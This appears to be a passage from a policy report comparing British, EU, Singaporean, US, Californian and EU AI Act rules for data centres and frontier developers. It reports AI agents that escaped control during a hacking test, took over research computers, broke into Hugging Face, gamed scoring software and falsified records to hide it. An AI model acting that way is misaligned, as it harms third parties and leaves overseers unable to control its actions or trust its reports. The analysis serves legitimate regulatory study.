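The British government made data centres part of the country's critical national infrastructure in September 2024. It promised operators more help in an emergency, but the status gave them no legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not yet law, would impose those duties. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords will take up the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Many of the bill's main reforms will then need secondary legislation before they take effect, as the law firm Travers Smith explained in *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

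UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would extend the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which already govern cyber security in energy, transport, health and drinking water. The version ministers introduced in November 2025 would cover data centres that serve other companies from 1 MW of rated IT load, the figure Australia has also proposed, and those that a company runs only for its own use from 10 MW.

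Britain's 10 MW threshold could be very important for frontier AI. Australia's proposal might miss a 550 MW campus that a developer built only to train its own models, but its capacity would be 55 times the British threshold.

A covered operator would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the security of the network and information systems that its service relies on. The 2018 Regulations define that security as the ability to resist any action that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or related services. Unlike Australia's definition of relevant impact, this protects the integrity of data as well as its confidentiality. An intruder who secretly altered model weights on a cloud provider's servers would therefore compromise the integrity of data, whether or not the model was part of the asset. The definition is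 also easier to apply to an AI agent because it refers to an "action" rather than a person.

The Bill's reporting rules would also help with theft. Operators would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter reported that qualifying incidents would include significant ones that affected the security of systems without immediately disrupting the service. A theft of model weights might be such an incident. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September the government further widened the range of data that companies must consider when deciding whether to report.

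Data centre operators would also have to identify the customers an incident had probably harmed, give them the relevant details and keep them informed. A landlord that found an intruder in its access control system would have to warn a tenant whose weights were at risk. The duty covers only customers. If agents at the site broke into a company that bought nothing from the operator, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the operator would not have to warn that company.

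The maximum fine in the Bill as introduced is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a large data centre company, this is a much heavier penalty than Australia's A$364,000. The Bill's security standards have attracted more criticism. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee concluded in November that the Bill falls short of the standards needed to protect the country. The committee wanted wider regulation and regulators with enough resources to enforce it.

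### Britain's proposed AI powers

Members of Parliament tried early on to add AI to the Bill. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman on science, proposed that operators should consider new kinds of machine-learning failure when reporting incidents. His amendment would have included failures whose effects had been "mitigated or prevented" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). A more drastic proposal, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, concerned "last-resort" powers for ministers in AI emergencies. It listed systems that could "escape human oversight" among the possible causes.

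The government moved in the same direction after the summer's incidents. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October that ministers were considering how the Bill could better address "AI cyber and loss of control risks". Narayan gave the example of reporting near misses, which could include warning signs like those OpenAI saw before the July attack. The government was also starting to plan its response to AI agents that cause serious harm.

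A week later, ministers proposed an amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described its purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation would follow, so the exact duties are still unknown.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model's developer could come under the Bill as a "critical supplier". Smith objected that Parliament would have little time to examine this power, and warned that regulation was already delaying British access to new models. Smith cited research finding that developers had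 delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU.

The objection about scrutiny is stronger, since ministers added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments. The 7% figure predates the clause, so it can't show how much further delay the clause would cause. Any such delay also has to be weighed against the chance of preventing another incident like July's.

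For a site like S7, the supplier route is limited because a developer that rents a hall is the landlord's customer, not its supplier. It would become a supplier only if the landlord used one of its models, for instance to run the cooling. The government might still reach the developer through a hospital or energy company that depended on its models, but a developer that was only training a new model there might have no such customers for it yet.

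### Two European directives

In December 2022, the EU adopted two critical infrastructure directives, which each member state must put into national law. The NIS2 Directive covers cyber security, and the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive covers dangers such as natural disasters, sabotage and terrorism.

The CER Directive looks more like Australia's scheme at first sight. Article 12 requires critical entities to assess, at least every four years, all relevant natural and man-made risks that could disrupt their essential services. Article 13 requires them to take measures against these risks and describe the measures in a resilience plan. The directive lists data centre service providers among the entities a country may identify as critical.

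Article 8, however, exempts digital infrastructure from both of these duties. An EU data centre therefore does not have to write the document that most resembles an Australian risk management program unless its own country requires it. In practice, identifying a data centre as critical mainly means that NIS2 treats it as an "essential entity", the more strictly supervised class, whatever its size.

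NIS2 covers most commercial data centre and cloud companies with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million. It sets no megawatt threshold. The preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes, so a developer's private training campus could fall outside NIS2 for the same reason it might fall outside Australia's proposed test. A developer that sold access to its models, rather than only training them, might still count as a cloud provider, because the directive counts software that customers use over a network as cloud computing.

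Article 21 sets the main duty. Companies must manage the risks to the systems they use for their operations or services, with an "all-hazards approach" that also protects the physical surroundings of those systems. A fire or a power cut therefore counts as well as a hacker. The article lists ten kinds of measure, including:

- incident handling, backups and crisis management;
- the security of suppliers and of newly acquired systems;
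- staff checks, access control and an inventory of assets;
- encryption and multifactor authentication.

The list is a minimum and does not mention AI, though the preamble describes AI as a technology that can help to detect attacks.

NIS2 covers harm to outsiders more fully than Australia's rules do. The measures must prevent or minimise the impact of incidents on the company's customers *and on other services*. In deciding how much protection is proportionate, the company must consider the social and economic impact of a possible incident. An operator whose weak controls let agents break out and damage another company could not easily argue that the damage was irrelevant to its duties.

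There still has to be an incident, so NIS2 helps little more than Australian law does with a customer who rents chips to attack banks. It does make the operator think harder about how attackers could exploit its services.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2, mainly to clarify its scope and make compliance easier. Britain, meanwhile, is moving closer to the current directive. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) described the changes in the British Bill as largely in line with NIS2, although the thresholds for data centres are quite different.

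### Singapore's test of disruption

In October 2023 a cooling fault at a Singapore data centre took down services at the banks DBS and Citibank, and about 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals failed. No attack caused the fault, so a cyber security law could do little to prevent a repeat.

Singapore has since passed two laws that use the term "foundational digital infrastructure". An amendment to the Cybersecurity Act in May 2024 applied it to cloud computing and data centre services. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity may designate a provider if the loss or impairment of its service could disrupt a large number of businesses or organisations in Singapore. The government brought other parts of the amendment into force in October 2025 but seems to have postponed this one.

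The second law, the Digital Infrastructure Bill, is broader. Parliament passed it in October 2026 to improve the security, resilience and energy efficiency of major data centres. According to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026), about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need licences. The media and communications regulator will be able to fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. Operators may also face action if they fail to deliver promised economic benefits.

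The test in the 2024 amendment suits hosting much better than training. If thousands of companies used a model hosted in Singapore, losing access to it could disrupt them all. A fire could destroy a data centre used only for training without interrupting any business except the developer's, however dangerous the model held there.

Under the amendment, a designated provider must report incidents that disrupt or degrade its service in Singapore or significantly affect its business there. Secretly copying a tenant's model weights might not meet either condition, because the provider's service would continue and the main loss would be the tenant's.

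The Cybersecurity Act's basic definition of an incident is much broader, covering an unauthorised act or activity, on or through a computer, that harms the security of that computer *or of another one*. An attack from a Singapore data centre on a company like Hugging Face would fit this definition, which does not require a human attacker. Under the narrow reporting test, the data centre would still not have to report many such attacks. The Act does not name AI as a hazard, although Singapore's cyber agency has published voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems.

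### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States has no general law that requires infrastructure operators to keep a written plan for all material risks. Some sectors, including electricity and pipelines, have binding rules, but data centres as a group do not. NERC's draft grid standards would bind large data centres, but only to protect the electricity network.

For AI, the federal government has relied on advice. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divided responsibilities among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. That division was useful because data centre companies and developers control different things. The framework advised computing providers to control access, protect their buildings and watch for suspicious activity.

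Two months later President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that had prompted much of this work, and the department dismissed the members of the advisory board that had helped write the framework. The revocation did not remove any duties on data centres, because the framework had never imposed any. In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration called for a new centre through which infrastructure operators could share information about AI threats.

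American agencies appear to have joined other governments in 2026 in publishing advice on AI agents. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* summarised the advice, which warns that agents can act unpredictably or interpret instructions in unexpected ways, and tells organisations to begin with small, low-risk tasks and keep their existing security controls. This is reasonable advice for a company adopting agents, but a developer that tests how well agents can break into computers cannot limit itself to low-risk tasks.

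### Stolen weights and uncontrolled models under each law

Suppose that NEXTDC owned the same campus in each jurisdiction, OpenAI rented a hall there, and the pending laws were in force. Two hazards show how much each regime covers: a foreign intelligence service copying a model's weights, and OpenAI's AI agents taking control of its cluster and breaking into another company.

| Regime | Stolen weights | Uncontrolled model |
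|---|---|---|
| Australia, baseline rules | A material risk, but with weak specific controls | General duty covers harm to the asset; little for outsiders |
| Britain, with the Bill | NEXTDC must secure its own systems and warn OpenAI of a harmful incident there | Covered if it compromises regulated systems; duties on AI still to come |
| EU, NIS2 | NEXTDC must secure its own systems and limit the effect on OpenAI | Covered if it compromises regulated systems; harm to other services also counts |
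| Singapore, 2024 amendment | Often not reportable, because the service continues | Reportable if it disrupts the service or significantly affects the provider's business |
| United States | No general infrastructure duty | No general infrastructure duty; voluntary advice on agents |

The British and European duties concern the systems that the operator uses to provide its service, so at a rented site they would probably cover only NEXTDC's own equipment, as the Australian cyber frameworks would. NEXTDC would be responsible for the weakness if the thief got in through the cooling controls, but it might have complied with all its duties if the thief used an OpenAI engineer's password. A cloud provider would have a much heavier duty, because it owns and runs the computers.

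EU reporting rules from 2024 make the division of responsibility clearer. For data centre and cloud companies, an incident is significant if it could lead to the theft of the company's own trade secrets. OpenAI's weights would be OpenAI's secrets, not NEXTDC's. Theft of customers' data can count separately if a "suspectedly malicious" action compromises data related to the service, and theft by a foreign spy would easily meet that condition.

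An uncontrolled agent would fit that last phrase less well. The agents of July 2026 were trying to find out how a test was scored, and it is debatable whether that is malice. The incident could still be reportable on other grounds, such as a large financial loss or an outage. NIS2 itself defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, regardless of who caused it or why. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) accordingly lists NIS2 among the laws that may apply to agents, depending on what an agent does, where it operates and who uses it.

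None of these regimes yet imposes a binding, specific requirement on data centre operators to contain AI agents or protect model weights. The closest is Article 21's general requirement for access control, which an EU operator could apply to agents. The EU's separate AI Act places safety duties on the developers of the most capable models, regardless of who owns the data centre.

Covering more sites therefore does not by itself widen the range of hazards that operators must guard against. Britain could lower its threshold from 1 MW to 100 kW and bring in hundreds of small sites without changing that range. NIS2 covers fewer private campuses than the British Bill would, but it takes more account of harm to other services.

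Coverage affects who has to act. If OpenAI owned the campus and used it only for training, it would be the regulated company under Britain's 10 MW threshold, and it can act on both hazards. It could still argue that the regulated service is the building with its power and cooling, so its duties do not extend to the computing cluster. British ministers could settle that point in the secondary legislation. Australia could avoid the same dispute by stating that the asset includes the computers.

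## Safety plans required of AI developers in California and the European Union

California and the European Union require a company that trains a frontier model to write a safety plan, wherever its computers are. Both laws define hazards by the harm a model could do to the public, so they cover much of what infrastructure law leaves out. OpenAI has to comply with California's law, and with the EU's for models it sells in Europe, even if it rents a hall at S7. But it would send its plans and reports to Californian and EU officials, not Australian officials, and neither law would impose any duties on NEXTDC.

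### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and its duties took effect in January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A modern AI chip performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations per second during training. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 290 days, and 100,000 would reach it in about a month.

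The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. It must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". As set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, this document must describe, among other things, how the developer:

- decides when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about that risk;
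- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The last item comes close to describing what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The law sets no minimum standard for the developer's approach, so a company that published a weak framework and followed it would probably comply. The Australian duty is stronger in this respect, because an operator must minimise material risks so far as reasonably practicable, whatever its program says.

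California has the advantage of making the plan public. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It must review the plan every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which has a high threshold. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

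1. giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The second and third describe software that acts without a person directing it, which none of Australia's hazard definitions does.

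Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of reportable incident: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control that causes death or injury, theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

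The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Frontier developers with too little revenue to count as large must still report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but the penalty section doesn't cover them. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train a frontier model, fail to report a serious incident and face no fine under SB 53.

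*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, compares SB 53 with later frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

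### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act has no revenue test. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" with adequate cybersecurity.

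The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to show in some other way that it complies. Signatories write a safety and security framework and must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

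For model weights, each signatory sets a "security goal" that names the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, which is close to RAND's level three. It must also cover "other expected threat actors", so a developer that expects an attack by a foreign intelligence service would have to plan for it. The Code does not require a developer to succeed against the most capable states, which RAND thought nobody could yet do.

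The Code's more specific measures include encryption, a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and restricted entry to data centres with regular inspections. OpenAI could not restrict entry to a hall at S7 without NEXTDC's help, so it would have to write the measure into the lease. The lease would then require NEXTDC to protect the weights, which the Australian cyber frameworks probably would not.

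Developers have owed these duties since August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, far more than either Australia or California could impose for a single breach. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

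### Stolen weights, uncontrolled models and malicious users

The two laws give quite different results for the hazards that cause trouble under Australia's rules.

| Hazard | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| A spy copies a model's weights | Framework must describe how the developer protects them; theft reportable only if it causes death or injury | Security goal and specific measures; report within five days |
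| Agents escape and break into another company | Framework must cover internal use; often not reportable if nobody is hurt | Loss of control is a named risk; serious breaches reportable, but some research models fall outside |
| A customer uses a hosted model to attack banks | Covered mainly if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the possible harm is very large | Cyber offence is a named risk |

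Though it was written for frontier AI, California's SB 53 has a weaker rule on reporting stolen model weights than Australia's critical infrastructure law. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and used them quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53, because nobody would have died or been injured. The law's chapter on whistleblowers defines the same incident more widely, to include loss of property, but that definition does not apply to the developer's duty to report. A covered data centre in Australia would have to report the theft within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, because the theft would harm the confidentiality of information held there.

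The July incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules on uncontrolled models, according to a Politico report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes, which did not trigger the law either.

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the provision on deceptive models could have applied. Some agents falsified records to hide their cheating. But the provision covers only deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so it is arguable whether the exclusion applies. The requirement to show increased catastrophic risk is the bigger obstacle, since the agents were mostly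 trying to fool scoring software.

The EU's reporting rules are better suited to such an incident. The Code lists cyberattacks and the copying of weights, including by the model itself, among the serious cybersecurity breaches that developers must report within five days. But the AI Act does not cover models that a company uses only for research and development before they reach the market. This exemption might apply to the research model that caused most of July's damage, but not to the model already on sale.

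Among the risks from malicious users, SB 53 covers help with weapons of mass destruction, no matter who asks for it. Its provision on cyberattacks is narrower. It applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it applies less clearly the more closely a criminal supervises the model. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people chose the targets and the model did most of the work, and it is debatable whether that was meaningful oversight. The EU avoids this question because its cyber offence category covers models that *enable* large attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.

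Neither law does much to restrain the customer in Good Ancestors' scenario, who rents chips in Sydney to train a model for hacking banks. A thousand chips running for a month would perform about 10²⁴ operations, 1% of California's threshold and 10% of the EU's. A specialised hacking model might not count as general-purpose either. Neither law applies to the data centre's operator.

### Fires, outages and landlords

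A developer's safety plan would be a poor substitute for a risk management program, because it leaves out most of the hazards that can stop a data centre from working. Suppose a battery fire at S7 disabled a hosted model and several hospitals lost their diagnostic tools. Even if patients died, SB 53 would not count this as a catastrophic risk, because the model would not have attacked anyone, evaded control or helped to make a weapon. Heatwaves, failed chillers, drone strikes and a shortage of replacement chips fall outside the definition for the same reason.

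The EU law comes slightly closer, because its definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure that results from an AI system's malfunction. A developer might have to report an outage that did lasting damage to an electricity network, but most outages are reversible. The duty to protect the model's physical infrastructure is about security and would not require OpenAI to keep a spare cluster for its customers.

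Both laws also omit the hazard to the electricity grid. NEXTDC's backup settings could destabilise Sydney's network even if every model on the site was safe, and OpenAI would have no reason to mention those settings in its framework.

### OpenAI's framework and the first enforcement

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's plan for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put a model's ability to undermine safeguards in a separate group for further research. A model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and only a model at the next level, "Critical", also needed them during development. OpenAI designed the framework on the assumption that most of the danger would come from users, but in July a test inside the company caused a dangerous incident. Constantin reported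 in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because of it.

A framework can create duties that the law does not specify, because a developer must comply with what it has published. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of a possible violation on this basis. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's complaint that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. Nobody could bring a similar complaint about an Australian program, because the public cannot see what an operator has promised. But holding developers to what they publish also gives them a reason to promise less.

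The state's main case, which does not depend on such a promise, began in November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

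No court has yet tested these allegations. The choice of public nuisance law is still revealing, because such a claim does not depend on 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state can also seek an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. Other legal systems also have general laws against endangering the public, but these usually apply after something has gone wrong and do not specify what a developer's plan should have contained.

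In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. According to Constantin, it wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research computers, which involved no third party. However, OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around internal controls.

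State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a tougher bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener called the narrower approach a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom has since moved some way towards Wiener's position. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

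The resulting proposals, in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would replace much of the reliance on companies' own plans. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and widen incident reporting. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down a model, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations are not yet binding. If they became law, data centre operators would have a practical interest in the shutdown plan, because cutting power to a whole hall to stop one model could also interrupt other work running there.

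Federal law could still weaken California's approach. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The federal alternative, a self-regulatory safety framework from the president, is much lighter. Developers were starting to adopt it, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A voluntary framework would not normally pre-empt a state law, but California could let developers meet their incident reporting duties by following federal guidance that is at least as strict.

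### Treating models as critical infrastructure

Australia could combine the two approaches by classifying important models as critical infrastructure assets, with the developer as the responsible entity. Global Shield Australia argued for this by describing four stages of dependence on AI. In the first stage, AI is an optional tool, and in the second, businesses need it to compete. In the third, most critical infrastructure uses it, but alternatives exist and recovery from a failure takes days. In the fourth, society can barely function without it, and recovery takes weeks or months. In December 2025 the group placed Australia between the second and third stages and wanted a legal pathway ready before the fourth.

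It suggested four indicators for deciding when a model should come under the Act:

- how many essential services and people depend on it;
- how hard it would be to switch to another model;
- how long recovery from a disruption would take;
- how much harm an outage or malfunction would cause.

The best argument for the proposal is that it would place the duty on the company able to carry it out. Good Ancestors made the same point, noting that data centres cannot see or mitigate all the relevant risks. The proposal would also address a problem that no single customer can solve. If many hospitals and banks rely on the same model, one faulty update could affect them all at once, however carefully each had written its own risk management program. Global Shield Australia also wanted developers to notify the government when someone used their systems to cause serious harm, which would fill the reporting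 gap that the attack on Hugging Face exposed.

But the indicators mostly measure dependence, which is a poor guide to whose agents are dangerous enough to need containing, though it would work well for deciding whose outages matter. The research model that broke into Hugging Face had no customers, so nobody depended on it or would have needed a substitute. It could qualify only under the last indicator, and only if officials counted harm to outsiders as the result of a malfunction. A widely used model that drafts letters could score much higher.

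Changing the asset would not by itself change the definition of relevant impact. A model that helped a customer attack a bank would still be available, reliable and unaltered, so the attack would not count as a relevant impact. Unless Parliament expanded the definition to include harm to the public, as California and the EU did, the new programs would have the same gap as the old ones.

Another objection is that a department used to data centres and pipelines lacks the expertise to regulate models. An inspector who can check a generator may be unable to judge a test for deception. This is a real difficulty, but the department already oversees payment systems and gas networks without knowing how to run them, and it could borrow testers from the AI Safety Institute that the government announced in November 2025. Specialist AI laws have not solved the problem either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi,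 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concluded that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Expertise also helps little without information, and the California Attorney General complained that OpenAI had answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

A stronger objection is that OpenAI already writes a framework for California and has signed the EU's Code, so a third document for the Australian government might add little except work. But Australia cannot rely on those two alone. SB 53 allows California's officials to pass incident reports to state agencies and the US federal government but does not mention foreign governments, so the Australian government might learn of an escape at S7 from the news.

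A modest first step would be to require any developer that trains or hosts a frontier model in Australia to give the department its existing framework, unredacted, and to report serious incidents to the department at the same time as it reports them elsewhere. The department could then ask for an Australian supplement covering what those frameworks leave out, such as outages and how the developer and its landlord divide the work. This would be little extra work for a developer like OpenAI. It would do less about developers too small to be covered by the foreign laws, because they would have no framework to hand over.
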